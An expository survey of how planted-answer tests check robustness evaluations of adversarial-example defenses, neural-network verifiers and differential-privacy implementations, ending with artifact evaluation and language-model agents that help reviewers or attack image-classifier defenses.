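Sen and colleagues' defense combines several networks that compute with different numerical precision. The attack in their evaluation worked properly, but the code gave it the model's original predictions as labels instead of the correct labels. An attack needs the correct label so that it can move the model's prediction away from it.

Attacking the model's prediction instead of the image's true label makes no difference when the prediction is correct. But if the model misclassifies a cat as a dog, the attack pushes the image away from "dog", and the model may then classify it correctly as a cat. An evaluation that checks only the final answer will count this as a success for the defense, even though the model was wrong before the attack.

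For example, suppose a model classifies 800 of 1,000 unaltered images correctly, and the attack fools it on all 800. If the attack also accidentally corrects 130 of the other 200, the reported robust accuracy will be 13% when the true figure is zero. The error can't exceed the share of unaltered images that the model misclassifies, which is 20% here. Counting all of those images as failures would remove the error.

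The binarization test could not reveal this mistake, because the two-class model always labels the original image correctly. The attack therefore receives the same label whether it is given the model's prediction or the correct label. Zimmermann and colleagues compare this to an integration bug in software, where a component works by itself but another part of the program calls it with the wrong inputs.

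The test was too easy when applied to Zhang and Wang's defense, a variant of adversarial training. Random guessing succeeded on more than 75% of the images, even though Zimmermann and colleagues had used ten times the usual number of inner points to make the test harder. They suspect many more inner points would have helped.

They count this case as an error of the test. But by their own rule, an attack should do substantially better than random guessing, and here even a perfect score would have been less than 25 points better. "Inconclusive" might be a fairer description than "passed". A reader who saw the random attack success rate (R-ASR) next to the score would know not to rely on that score, whereas nothing in the test's output would have warned anyone about Sen's evaluation.

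### Four successful attacks that failed

Four of the better attacks scored higher than the originals but still failed the test. Zimmermann and colleagues take this as a sign that even better attacks exist. The researchers who broke Pang's image-mixing defense had noted that their attack could be improved. For Mustafa's defense and for Zhang and Xu's, the better attacks were standard components of AutoAttack that nobody had adapted to either defense.

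This interpretation was right for Mustafa's defense, because FAB passed the test and reduced accuracy much further than Auto-PGD did. Zimmermann and colleagues don't report a stronger attack for the other three defenses. The test may have correctly identified room for improvement, or the planted examples may have been harder to find than the real ones.

A successful break stands even if the attack fails the test, because anyone can check the altered images. A failed test matters only when someone uses the attack's failure to break a model as evidence that the model is robust.

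### What eleven out of thirteen can support

The test identified 11 of the 13 flawed evaluations (85%). If these 13 had been a random sample of flawed evaluations, the exact 95% confidence interval for the detection rate would be about 55% to 98%.

The thirteen evaluations were not a random sample. The study needed working attack code, and other researchers had already shown that eleven of them were flawed, so their flaws may be easier to detect than most. All the defenses were image classifiers or detectors with the same type of limit on the attacker. The interval accounts only for chance, so the real uncertainty is larger.

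The number of attacks that fail also depends on how hard the test is. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend making the test easier until the attack succeeds, but the settings they list place the dividing line extremely close to the planted point for every defense. They show results at easier settings only for Mustafa's defense, where both weaker attacks did better. Some of the eleven attacks might therefore have passed an easier test that was still hard to pass by random guessing. This is hard to imagine for the attack on Sarkar's defense, which scored 0.04, but an attack that narrowly failed could have passed.

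More importantly, the study can't show how often the test fails a sound evaluation, because none of the thirteen original evaluations was sound. Nine of the better attacks passed the test and four failed, which would mean a false-alarm rate of 31% if all thirteen were strong enough. But at least one of the four failures was justified, and Zimmermann and colleagues built two of the nine passing attacks themselves, with the test available to guide them.

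The false-alarm rate determines what a failed test means. Suppose researchers run the test on 200 evaluations, half of them flawed, and it detects 85 of the 100 flawed ones:

| False-alarm rate | Evaluations that fail | Flawed among those | Evaluations that pass | Sound among those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90 | 85 (94%) | 110 | 95 (86%) |
| 40% | 125 | 85 (68%) | 75 | 60 (80%) |

The 2022 results don't rule out either rate. If the lower one is right, a reviewer could reasonably treat a failed test as near proof of a flawed evaluation, but if the higher one is right, almost a third of the developers who failed the test would have done nothing wrong.

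Certified defenses could help measure how often the binarization test raises false alarms. For one small CIFAR-10 network, the certification proof shows that the best attack missed adversarial examples on at most 0.4% of images. If an attack like that failed the test, the failure would be a false alarm. Testing a few dozen such attacks would give a usable estimate of the false-alarm rate.

### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

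The test has been used at least once since 2022, on a defense that Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan proposed in *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024). The defense combines predictions from several layers of a network, which receives the image at multiple resolutions with random noise added. Attacks on it tended to produce perturbations that looked to people like the attacker's target class, which seemed a convincing sign that the model processed images somewhat as people do.

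Fort and Lakshminarayanan evaluated the defense with AutoAttack. For quick tests during development, they used two of its four attacks on 128 images, and for detailed tests they used 1,024 images. Because the model contains random components, they finished with AutoAttack's slower version for randomized models, on 128 images. They did not tune the defense against this version, which is good practice. A sample of 128 has a margin of error of up to 9 percentage points, but this was a small problem compared with the weakness of the attack.

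In *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, Jie Zhang, Kristina Nikolić, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr re-evaluated a defense against adversarial examples. In the binarization test, the defense's original evaluation found the planted example only 60% of the time, short of the 95% needed to pass. The four researchers then wrote an adaptive attack that reduced the defense's robust accuracy almost to zero, according to the first version of the paper (November 2024).

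That attack contained a bug, which Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, describes in detail. The attack ran PGD for up to 20 rounds. Within each round, the code correctly limited the change to 8/255, but it measured the change from the image that the previous round had produced instead of from the original. The total change could therefore grow with every round:

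largest possible change after n rounds = n · 8/255

When Fort reran the code, the change reached about 15.8/255 in the second round, 23.6/255 in the third and 30.5/255 in the fourth. After 20 rounds it could be as large as 160/255, more than enough to turn any photograph solid gray.

Fort found the bug in December 2024, shortly before the NeurIPS conference. He had written his own version of the attack, which tracked the size of the change, and couldn't reproduce the published result. He then looked at the original code. Zhang agreed with his assessment by email on December 10, and Tramèr publicly acknowledged the mistake two days later.

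With the bug fixed, the attack reduced robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 62% to 11%, and the corrected paper credits Fort with finding the error. The defense wasn't quite as weak as the first refutation had suggested, but 11% is a quarter of the robust accuracy of the best adversarially trained model from 2018. The bug was in the new adaptive attack, so it doesn't affect the original evaluation's 60% score in the binarization test.

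Fort also measured a robust accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100 against attacks that stayed within the limit. This is consistent with the 11%, because he used a different dataset and a much larger model than the demonstration version Zhang and colleagues attacked. He calls the result preliminary and accepts that the defense is somewhat vulnerable to adaptive attacks.

He adds that some successful attacks on his model also fool people. At a lecture in November 2024, he showed the audience two altered images and a short list of possible answers. Most saw a road where there had been a house, and a mountain where there had been sea, as the model did. If this were common, some of the answers counted as failures would be reasonable for ambiguous pictures. Two images and a restricted choice of answers are not enough to tell how common it is.

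The binarization test is a positive control, so it can reveal an attack that misses adversarial examples it should find. It is not designed to catch a bug like the one in the first refutation, where the attack found adversarial examples that were invalid. Detecting that kind of bug requires measuring the distance between the original and altered images, or running the attack on a model whose robustness is proven. If the attack succeeds on an image with a valid proof, it must have changed the image by more than the allowed distance.

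This use of the test was also not fully independent, because Carlini and Tramèr co-wrote both papers. It still shows that the test can be adapted to an unusual design and can detect weakness even in AutoAttack, the standard tool in the field.

### The score is not a correction factor

It would be convenient if an attack's test score also indicated how much a paper had overstated robustness. An attack that finds 60% of the planted examples might be expected to find about 60% of the real ones, and readers could then correct the published figure. Three cases allow a rough check. The last column gives the images that the model got wrong in the original evaluation, as a share of those it got wrong under the better attack:

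| Defense | Test score | Original robust accuracy | Under better attack | Failures found originally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarkar | 0.04 | 60.15% | At most 1% | About 40% |
| Yang | 0.26 (lower of two) | 99% | Below 12% | About 1% |
| Ensemble everything everywhere | 0.60 | 62% | 11% | About 43% |

The last column includes images that the models got wrong without an attack, which makes the original attacks look somewhat better than they were. Even so, Sarkar's attack clearly did far worse in the test than on the real defense, and Yang's did far better. The test's difficulty depends on where the tester puts the planted example and the dividing line, so it can differ from the difficulty of attacking the real defense. A low score is a reason to distrust the published number, but getting a more accurate one requires a better attack.

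### Whether researchers use the test

Zimmermann and colleagues hoped that active tests would become a standard part of evaluations and make future publications more reliable. There is little sign of this so far. Five searches of the preprint server arXiv and one general web search found only one later paper that used the binarization test, the re-evaluation of "Ensemble everything everywhere". The searches did not include a citation index, so they may have missed other uses. They also found no study comparing publications before and after the test appeared, though none was designed specifically to find one.

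Flawed evaluations continued to get through peer review. In May 2024, two years after the test appeared, Carlini complained in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* that a leading security conference had "again" accepted a broken defense, SABRE. In July 2025, Cinà and colleagues still described the evaluation of attack methods as often "inconsistent and unreliable". These are the opinions of researchers who work on better evaluations, and they don't show whether the problem has become more or less common.

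A more careful paper from the same period illustrates what an active test could add. *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (Kulkarni and Weng, 2024), presented at the computer-vision conference ECCV, describes a defense that can be added to an already trained network. The network processes each image twice. The first pass, on a slightly noisy copy, produces a provisional answer, and the second keeps mainly the neurons that matter for that answer.

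Kulkarni and Weng used only passive checks for gradient masking. They concluded that the gradients were reliable because multi-step attacks outperformed single-step attacks, a larger epsilon reduced accuracy almost to zero, and the black-box Square Attack was weaker than the full AutoAttack.

Another of their results points the other way. On one CIFAR-10 model, running AutoAttack directly on the defended network left 60.26% accuracy. Adversarial examples computed on the same network without the defense left only 57.53%. Full access should never make an attack weaker, so the direct attack was missing something. Kulkarni and Weng noticed that such transferred attacks were stronger, and they sensibly based their main claim on the worst result for each image across nine attacks:

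| Version (CIFAR-10) | AutoAttack | Worst of nine attacks |
|---|---|---|
| No added defense | 56.17% | 56.12% |
| Neuron selection without noise | 59.00% | 56.12% |
| Neuron selection with noise | 60.26% | 57.46% |

Without the noise, adding the other attacks eliminated the entire gain seen under AutoAttack. With the noise, 1.3 points of the gain remained. This may be a real improvement, or it may remain only because none of the nine attacks deals properly with the combination of noise and neuron selection. Planting an adversarial example and running all nine attacks might settle the question, but more passive checks probably wouldn't.

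The standard binarization test would need changes first, because the defense chooses neurons according to the class it expects, and replacing the ten classes with two would alter the defense. The time required may also discourage people. Kulkarni and Weng needed about six hours to measure robust accuracy once, while the thirteen-defense study averaged roughly 190 hours per defense, although on older graphics cards and with more than one attack.

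Even a test that detected every weak evaluation would not improve the literature by itself. Developers would have to run it, set the difficulty high enough, and strengthen the attack or withdraw the claim when the evaluation failed the test. Reviewers would have to notice when the test was missing. The 2022 study and the 2024 re-evaluation concern only detection, and in both, the people running the test were looking for flaws in other people's work. A developer who wants the defense to succeed might use the test differently.

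Measuring how active tests affect published results would require re-attacking a representative set of published defenses, some evaluated with an active test and some without, and comparing how far their robust accuracy fell. Careful researchers may be more likely to run such tests, however, so a difference between the groups might not be due to the tests. Comparing papers from before and after 2022 would be easier but less informative, because AutoAttack and the RobustBench leaderboard came into use only shortly before the binarization test, which makes their effects hard to separate. The most convincing design would assign the test at random, for instance by having a conference require it for half of the defense papers submitted.

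## Planted-answer tests for verifiers and privacy guarantees

A defense that comes with a proof still needs this kind of test. The proof is about the algorithm, so a bug in the program that implements it can make the guarantee false even though the mathematics is right. Researchers have used planted answers to test two kinds of software that come with guarantees: neural-network verifiers and training methods that protect privacy.

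### What a verifier does

A neural-network verifier tries to prove a statement about every input in a region. For a classifier, the region is usually an epsilon-ball, and the statement is that the correct class always has the highest score:

h(x) = score of the correct class − highest other score > 0 for every x in the ball

The verifier can't try every x, so it computes a lower bound on h for the whole ball. If the bound is above zero, the verifier returns "verified". If not, the bound may be too loose, so the verifier splits the problem into smaller pieces and bounds each one.

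Suppose the input is a single number between −1 and 1, and

h(x) = 0.5 + max(0, x) − x

Bounding each term separately gives a lower bound of 0.5 + 0 − 1 = −0.5, which is too low to show that h is positive, so the verifier splits the range at zero. On the left half, max(0, x) is 0 and −x is at least 0, so h is at least 0.5. On the right half, max(0, x) and −x cancel, so h is 0.5. This proves that h is positive on the whole range.

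If the last term were −2x instead, h would still be at least 0.5 on the left half but negative for every x above 0.5. A verifier with a bug that skips the right half would return "verified" anyway.

When a verifier reports a violation, it can supply a counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network. A "verified" result usually comes with no comparable evidence. Somebody has to find a counterexample to refute that result, and on hard problems the known attacks don't find any.

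*SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes a case from the 2023 VNN-COMP, an annual competition for verifiers. One set of problems used vision transformers, a type of image network that is hard to verify. Marabou marked every problem in the set as verified, and no other entrant could produce a counterexample. The result later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver that Marabou relied on.

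### Hiding a counterexample

SoundnessBench is a collection of small networks in which Zhou and colleagues planted counterexamples. Many verifiers first run a quick attack such as PGD. If that attack finds the planted point, the verifier correctly reports a violation and never runs the code that constructs proofs. Testing that code therefore requires hiding the planted point from attacks, whereas in the binarization test a good attack should find it.

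For each network, Zhou and colleagues drew 20 random inputs with random labels. For ten of them, they chose a point close to a corner of the epsilon-ball, with every input value changed by at least 98% of the allowed distance. They then trained the network toward two goals:

- **Get the planted point wrong, but only narrowly.** Training stops pushing once the wrong class leads by 0.01, because a larger lead makes the point easier for an attack to find.
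- **Get everything else right.** Adversarial training on all 20 inputs removes the counterexamples that an attack can find.

These goals conflict, and correcting the network at one point tended to undo corrections from earlier rounds. Zhou and colleagues therefore trained on the last 300 perturbations the attack had produced for each input. When they trained on only the newest perturbation, no planted counterexample stayed hidden.

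After training, the researchers attacked the networks with AutoAttack and with PGD, using 1,000 starting points and 5,000 steps, and discarded every planted input on which an attack succeeded. Of the 260 counterexamples planted in 26 networks, 206 remained. The benchmark also contains 260 inputs without a planted counterexample, so developers can't assume that every "verified" result is wrong.

The networks take only 10 to 75 numbers as input, and the data are random. Zhou and colleagues defend this by noting that verifiers often run out of time on larger problems, and a run that gives no answer can't reveal a bug in the verifier.

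They tested four verifiers, some in more than one version or mode, and three wrongly verified inputs that had a planted counterexample. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed on networks with average pooling, a layer that replaces small patches of the input with their averages. On one of these networks, α,β-CROWN wrongly verified all nine planted inputs in one mode and six in another. Both verifiers use the same library, which assumed that the patches lie exactly side by side and computed wrong bounds without warning when they didn't. The library's developers have since fixed the error.

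The 2023 version of Marabou wrongly verified 29 of the 30 planted inputs on three other networks, two of them vision transformers. Its developers suspect that the connection to the external solver is at fault, but the exact cause is unknown.

People usually check verifiers by comparing their answers. That would not have worked well for the pooling bug, because two verifiers that use the same faulty library tend to agree. Comparing success rates would also have been misleading. On the transformer inputs without planted counterexamples, Marabou "verified" 100% and the other two verifiers that could handle these networks verified none, so someone who saw only those figures might have thought Marabou was far ahead.

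### The 2025 verification competition

Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the competition included a version of SoundnessBench with 50 problems, all of which had a counterexample. A correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 150. As on the other benchmarks, an answer of "verified" counted as wrong only if some entrant produced a valid counterexample, so the scoring did not use the known answers.

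The organizers scored the results twice. The first scoring accepted a counterexample only if it violated the property exactly when they ran it on their own machines. The second allowed a tolerance of one millionth, because rounding differs slightly between machines. Three verifiers appear in the results:

| Verifier | Counterexamples found | Wrongly "verified" | Points, exact check | Points, with tolerance |
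|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 50 | 0 | 500 | 500 |
| NeuralSAT | 30 | 12 | 420 | −1,500 |
| CORA | 0 | 18 | 180 | −2,700 |

Under the exact check, NeuralSAT and CORA earned points for answers known to be wrong from how the benchmark was built. α,β-CROWN also received credit for a counterexample on all 50 problems, so this scoring rewarded contradictory answers to the same question. Kaulen and colleagues cite rounding as the reason for the two scorings, but only in general terms. Some counterexamples may violate the property so narrowly that the result depends on the machine, which would make the wrong answers more understandable. But a verifier that ignores rounding can still give a false guarantee about the network people actually run.

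α,β-CROWN's perfect score is weaker evidence than the other verifiers' failures, because its team had proposed this benchmark and knew that every problem had a counterexample.

Another benchmark, SAT ReLU, encodes 100 logic puzzles with known answers as networks, half with a counterexample and half without. NeuralSAT and CORA answered all 100 correctly, so doing well on one set of known answers did not guarantee doing well on another. SobolBox got 33 wrong. It relies on sampling, and its developer describes its "verified" answers as unsound.

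Most of the competition's problems have no known answer. On one set of 200 image problems, a verifier called NNV ranked first under the exact check after reporting that it had verified 190. When the check allowed the tolerance, other entrants' counterexamples contradicted 19 of those answers, and NNV ranked last. Nobody knows whether any of the other 171 are wrong. The organizers plan to explore scoring with known answers where they exist.

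### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much the result of a computation can depend on any one person's record. A training method M satisfies it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible results,

P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) is in S) + δ

Here ε is the privacy parameter, not the size of an epsilon-ball. It limits how much more likely any result can become when a record is included, so a smaller ε means stronger privacy. The other parameter, δ, is a small allowance for cases in which the limit fails, often 0.00001. Leaving δ aside, including a record can make any result at most 1.23 times as likely when ε is 0.21, and at most almost 3,000 times as likely when ε is 8.

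The standard method for training neural networks with differential privacy is DP-SGD. At each training step, it computes a separate gradient for every record in a batch and clips any gradient that exceeds a fixed length, shortening it to that length. It then sums the gradients and adds random noise in proportion to the fixed length, to mask the contribution of any single record. If the code underestimates how much one record can contribute, it adds too little noise. Training still runs without visible errors, and the model becomes more accurate because there is less noise.

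### Auditing with a canary

An audit tests whether a program keeps its promised ε. Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2025), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing*, survey many variants. A basic one works like this:

1. Choose a canary, a record likely to leave a strong trace in the model, such as an image with a wrong label.
2. Train many models on a dataset without the canary and many on the same dataset with it.
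3. Run the simplest membership inference attack on each model, guessing that it saw the canary if its loss on the canary is below some threshold.
4. Compute the true positive rate (TPR), the share of models trained with the canary for which the guess is "yes", and the false positive rate (FPR), the same share for the other models.

"The guess is yes" is one possible set of results, so differential privacy requires that TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ. Rearranging this gives a lower bound on the program's real ε:

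ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR)

The proof gives an upper bound on ε. If the audit shows that ε exceeds this bound, the guarantee is false for this program.

Suppose a method claims an ε of 1 with a δ of 0.00001. The auditor trains 1,000 models with the canary and 1,000 without, and guesses "yes" for 300 of the first group and 50 of the second. The bound is

ln((0.3 − 0.00001) / 0.05) ≈ 1.79

This exceeds 1, but the result could be partly due to chance. The auditor therefore replaces the measured rates with the lowest plausible TPR and the highest plausible FPR. At 95% confidence, these are about 27% and 6.5%, which lowers the bound to about 1.4, so the claim still fails. Without this correction, a single correct "yes" and no false ones would give an infinite ε.

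### The 2022 audit

*Debugging Differential Privacy* (Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues, 2022) audited Backpropagation Clipping, a variant of DP-SGD with public code. The variant reached 98.9% accuracy on MNIST with a claimed ε of 0.21, which would have beaten the state of the art by a factor of 30.

Their canary was a mislabeled digit with a checkerboard pattern in one corner. They chose the image by trying 25 candidates and set the threshold in another preliminary run. They then discarded all those models, because reusing them would have biased the result. For the audit itself, they trained 100,000 models with the canary and 100,000 without:

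| | Models trained with the canary | Models trained without it |
|---|---|---|
| Guess "yes" | 4,922 | 174 |
| Cautious limit | At least 4,491 | At most 274 |

The measured rates would give an ε of about 3.34. With the cautious limits, the bound is 2.79, more than ten times the claimed value, and the chance of getting such a result by luck is below one in ten billion. Tramèr and colleagues estimate that training just 1,000 models would have been enough to refute the claim at 99% confidence, in about eight hours on one graphics card.

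The cause was a small mistake in the code. The loss was an average over a batch of 4,096 images, so each image's training signal was already divided by 4,096 before clipping. The code divided by 4,096 again when it calculated how much noise to add, which made the noise 4,096 times too small. Tramèr and colleagues knew of two similar mistakes in other privacy software. The developers accepted the finding and began increasing the noise, which makes the model considerably less accurate.

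A passive check could also have caught the error. If each image contributes at most s to a batch's gradient, the total can't exceed s times the number of images, but in the original code it did.

### Bugs in privacy libraries

An audit of this kind shows that something is wrong but not where. In *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026) examine the program's internal steps instead. They run the program on one dataset and record the random noise and the outputs of the noise-adding steps. They then run it on a dataset that differs in one record, forcing those steps to return the same outputs as before. Anything that isn't supposed to depend on private data should be the same in both runs. They also check whether the inputs to the noise-adding steps changed by more than the code assumes.

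They examined 12 open-source libraries and reported 13 privacy violations. In one library, the noise formula could give zero under certain settings, in which case the program released the true value. Another used its privacy budget twice but counted only one use. Opacus, a widely used library for private training, used the exact size of the dataset, which is private under the privacy definition Opacus follows. This leak matters mainly for small datasets.

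Cebere and colleagues stopped examining each implementation at the first bug, so their count may have missed others. Their method shares the main idea of an audit, which is to change one record and know in advance what must stay the same, but it doesn't plant a canary in a trained model.

### Auditors tested on broken code

Training thousands of models is too expensive for large networks, so newer audits plant many canaries in a single training run. Agrawal, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Ask Gauss*, tested three such auditors on versions of DP-SGD that they had broken on purpose. All versions claimed an ε of 8, so an auditor detects the error if its lower bound is above 8:

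| Version of DP-SGD | True ε | Steinke and colleagues, 2023 | Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2025 | Agrawal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 8.00 | 3.33 | 4.70 | 6.65 |
| Noise set for half the real clipping length | 21.98 | 5.54 | 9.40 | 15.84 |
| Twice as many training steps as planned | 12.12 | 4.32 | 6.65 | 9.78 |
| Records sampled twice as often as assumed | 18.88 | 5.53 | 9.37 | 16.16 |

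The oldest auditor missed all three errors, the second found two, and the new one found all three. None raised a false alarm on the correct version. This experiment is an active test of the auditors. Unlike the study of the binarization test, it includes a correct case, although only one.

The new auditor gets tighter bounds by assuming that the canaries' scores follow a bell curve, which fits DP-SGD well but may not fit other methods. It also requires access to the noisy gradient at every training step. More generally, according to Annamalai and colleagues, audits of complex methods tend either to be too loose to find many bugs or to require changes to the program and assume unrealistically powerful attackers.

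They also write that if an auditor fails to refute a guarantee, users can be assured, at some level of confidence, that it holds. That seems too strong, because the 2023 auditor failed to refute three false guarantees. Tramèr and colleagues point out that a differential privacy guarantee covers every possible record, so failing to refute it with one canary wouldn't have confirmed it.

### Privacy defenses without a proof

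Some developers of privacy defenses forgo a proof of privacy in the hope of a more accurate model, and instead cite failed membership inference attacks as evidence that the defense works. In *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) re-examined five such defenses and found that the original evaluations had underestimated the leakage by about a factor of ten.

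One reason was that the evaluations averaged over all records. If an attack identifies 10 of 10,000 people with certainty and guesses about the rest, its average success is close to chance, even though those 10 people have no privacy. Aerni and colleagues therefore measured leakage on canaries designed to resemble the most vulnerable records, and adapted their attacks to each defense.

They also compared the defenses with DP-SGD, tuned for high accuracy by adding so little noise that its proven ε was too large to give a meaningful privacy guarantee. None of the five defenses combined privacy and accuracy better than this baseline.

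A mislabeled image is a fair test of a differential privacy claim, because the definition covers every record. The test is easier to dispute for a defense claimed only to resist realistic attacks, because the image is not a real patient's record and may leak more than any real record would. But real datasets also contain unusual records, and the people in those records presumably expect the same protection as everyone else.

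### Comparison with the binarization test

| Test | What the tester plants | Bad result | What it proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binarization test | An adversarial example in a modified copy of the defense | The attack misses it | The attack can miss adversarial examples on a similar model |
| SoundnessBench | A counterexample hidden from attacks | The verifier returns "verified" | The verifier gives false guarantees |
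| Privacy audit | A canary in the training data | The guesses are better than ε allows | The program breaks its guarantee |

A failed test is stronger evidence of an error when the claim comes with a proof. An attack that fails the binarization test may still have been strong enough to test the original defense. A verifier must never return "verified" when a counterexample exists, so one such case proves an error unless rounding explains it. A privacy auditor can make the risk of a false alarm as small as desired by training more models, as long as the statistical assumptions hold.

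Even so, a bug in a verifier doesn't make all its proofs wrong. The pooling error, for instance, doesn't affect networks without that kind of layer.

A good result is much less conclusive in all three tests. Zhou and colleagues measured this for SoundnessBench by adding artificial bugs to α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT. In one experiment, the verifiers split the problem into pieces and randomly ignored some of them. They wrongly "verified" a planted input only when they ignored at least 38% to 45% of the new pieces in every round. In another, the verifiers used ranges that were too narrow, and the test exposed the error only when the ranges had shrunk by 26% to 50%. A verifier with a smaller bug of either kind would have passed, probably because it still ran out of time on these inputs instead of returning a wrong answer.

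Some verifiers avoid this problem by producing, with each answer, a proof that a separate, simpler program can check. The competition's organizers want to require such proofs eventually, but most current verifiers don't produce them.

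## Checks by conferences, reviewers and AI agents

A competition can require verifiers to supply a proof with every answer, but a conference can't require that of most papers. Reviewers have a few weeks to judge a paper's text and rarely have time to rerun its experiments. To catch more errors, researchers have proposed having people run a paper's code or publish refutations, and having AI models assist reviewers or attack a defense themselves.

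### Artifact evaluation

An artifact is the code, data and other material behind a paper. In artifact evaluation, a committee of volunteers tries to use the artifact and awards badges. The usual badges mean that the artifact is available online, that it works, or that the committee obtained the paper's main results with it. ReproDB's *Systems vs. Security*, part of a database of these evaluations, counts 2,170 artifacts at eight security conferences since 2017. At one of them, NDSS, 70 of the 114 artifacts evaluated in 2026 earned the badge for reproduced results, according to ReproDB's *Security Conferences*.

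Keita and Homan (2026) point out in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* that artifact evaluation is optional, that it usually comes after acceptance and so can't affect the decision, and that most badges certify only that the code can produce results. The timing has begun to change. For its 2026 conference, USENIX Security expected artifacts to be available when researchers submitted their papers, although it decided only in late July which ones worked and reproduced the results. An analysis of 13 conferences in *ReproDB* (2026) found that open-science policies are the most effective way to get researchers to take part in artifact evaluation.

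The badge for reproduced results comes closest to testing a claim. At IEEE S&P, the conference that accepted SABRE, the committee has to obtain the paper's main results from the artifact. The conference asks the researchers to state the key claims that the committee will check. If a defense's developers tested it with a weak attack, even a careful committee will get the same inflated figure and award the badge. The paper's reviewers might object to the attack, but they work separately from the committee. SIGOPS's *Lessons from Five Years of Artifact Evaluation at EuroSys* lists this separation among the persistent problems at EuroSys, a systems conference, because it leads to mismatched expectations about what the committee should reproduce.

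Evidence on whether committees improve the code is mixed. Keita and Homan cite the first study by Olszewski and colleagues as finding no statistically significant improvement, but only one conference in that study had an established committee. The later study by Olszewski and colleagues allows a better comparison because two of its conferences, ACSAC and WiSec, introduced committees in 2017. At ACSAC, artifacts that had gone through the committee ran more often than those that had not, by 7 to 54 percentage points (95% confidence interval). At WiSec, the interval was −18 to 27 points, so the committee may have helped a lot or not at all.

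ACSAC's committee spends a month going back and forth with the researchers, who can fix problems as they come up, while WiSec's committee tries the artifact and reports the outcome. Olszewski and colleagues think this may explain the difference between the conferences' results. ACSAC's result may also reflect a greater willingness to submit code among people whose code is tidy. Badges were also unreliable in individual cases. One paper had all three badges, but its online files produced only supplementary figures. Some artifacts with a lower badge reproduced everything their papers claimed.

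### Ninety-seven artifacts with the top badge

A badge describes an artifact at the time of the evaluation. Mirkovic, Liang and Balenson (2026), in *Measuring Ease of Reuse for Security Research Artifacts with Results-Reproduced Badges*, tried to use 97 artifacts from ACSAC and PETS, a privacy conference, some from 2020 and some from a recent year. All had badges for reproduced results. The three researchers followed the published instructions, didn't contact anyone for help, and generally stopped after an hour. They could search the web and ask AI models when something went wrong. Ballon, in *Even Verified Cybersecurity Research Artifacts Can Be Hard to Reuse*, gives the counts:

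| Stage | Artifacts left |
|---|---|
| Had the badge | 97 |
| Could be found and were complete | 85 |
| Needed no special hardware or software | 62 |
| Ran within an hour | 43 |
| Took less than ten minutes of active effort | 23 |

In the study, 43 of 97 artifacts (44%) worked, with those that needed unusual equipment counted as failures. Of the 62 that the team had the equipment to run, 69% worked. Three artifacts had already stopped working four months after their evaluation.

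The result from Mirkovic and colleagues matters to researchers who want to run a stronger attack on a published defense, because they first have to get the defense working. Mirkovic and colleagues did not check whether the papers' claims were true. They propose "living artifacts", which others can update as software changes while the original version stays available.

### Signed records of experiments

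Even a committee that reproduces a paper's numbers can't tell whether the original numbers came from the same code. Keita and Homan illustrate the problem by showing readers two tables of plausible but invented results and asking which is real. They also cite a meta-analysis of surveys in which about 2% of scientists admitted to fabricating, falsifying or modifying data at least once.

Their remedy is nonrepudiation, a term from computer security for a record whose maker can't later deny it. A program watches the experiment and records fingerprints of the code, settings and output, along with the reported results and the activity of the hardware. It doesn't read the dataset. An independent service then signs a hash of the record, which is a short string that changes if anything in the record changes. The researchers don't hold the signing key, so they can't produce a valid signature for an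 altered record:

chance that an altered record passes ≤ chance of forging a signature + chance of finding another record with the same hash

Both chances on the right are practically zero. Keita and Homan have built such a system, K-Veritas, which already has a public registry. It also counts every run it observes, including failed ones, which makes it harder to publish only the best run.

The guarantee covers only what the program observed. Researchers can still do their unsuccessful runs elsewhere, and a tampered operating system can give the program false information. Keita and Homan also concede that someone could write a script that keeps the hardware busy and prints invented numbers.

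A signed record would not have helped with most of the broken defenses, because the developers actually ran a weak attack and got a high score. It would have helped with SABRE, where Carlini concluded that the last released code could not have produced the published results. A signed fingerprint of the original code would have shown which version the developers used.

### Language models as assistants

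Artifact evaluation takes a lot of human labor, so Heye, Kindermann and colleagues tried to automate parts of it in *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs*. Their toolkit has three steps:

1. A language model reads the paper and the instructions that come with its code. The toolkit uses the model's internal signals to score how reproducible the work appears.
2. An AI agent tries to install and run the code in an isolated environment. It reads each error message and decides what to try next.
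3. A classifier uses similar internal signals to look for the common mistakes that Arp and colleagues had described in security papers.

They compared the results of the first two steps with the verdicts that Olszewski and colleagues had reached by hand. Together, the steps classified just over 72% of the papers correctly. The agent set up 28% of the artifacts that people had been able to run.

Whether 72% is good depends on the mix of papers. In the human study, 44% of the papers with code had code that ran, and 20% gave the published result. A tool that predicted failure for all of them would be right 56% of the time about whether the code runs and 80% of the time about whether it gives the published result. Researchers can also write the paper and the instructions to get a good score in the first step, which would matter if a conference relied on that step.

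The third step detected seven pitfalls with an F1 score above 0.92, but a common pitfall makes a high score easy. Sampling bias affected 90% of the 30 papers at least partly, so simply flagging every paper would give

F1 = 2 × 0.9 × 1 / (0.9 + 1) ≈ 0.95

Heye and colleagues intend the toolkit to support human reviewers, and it seems most useful for the tedious part of their work. When the agent fails to run an artifact, the evaluator still gets a log of what it tried. An agent that improves on 28% would save volunteers a lot of time, but it would only run the attack that came with the paper.

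### AI agents that attack defenses

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents can do the harder job of finding a better attack, in this case against defenses for image classifiers. An agent gets a defense's code, 1,000 images and a limit on how much it may change them, and has to return the altered images.
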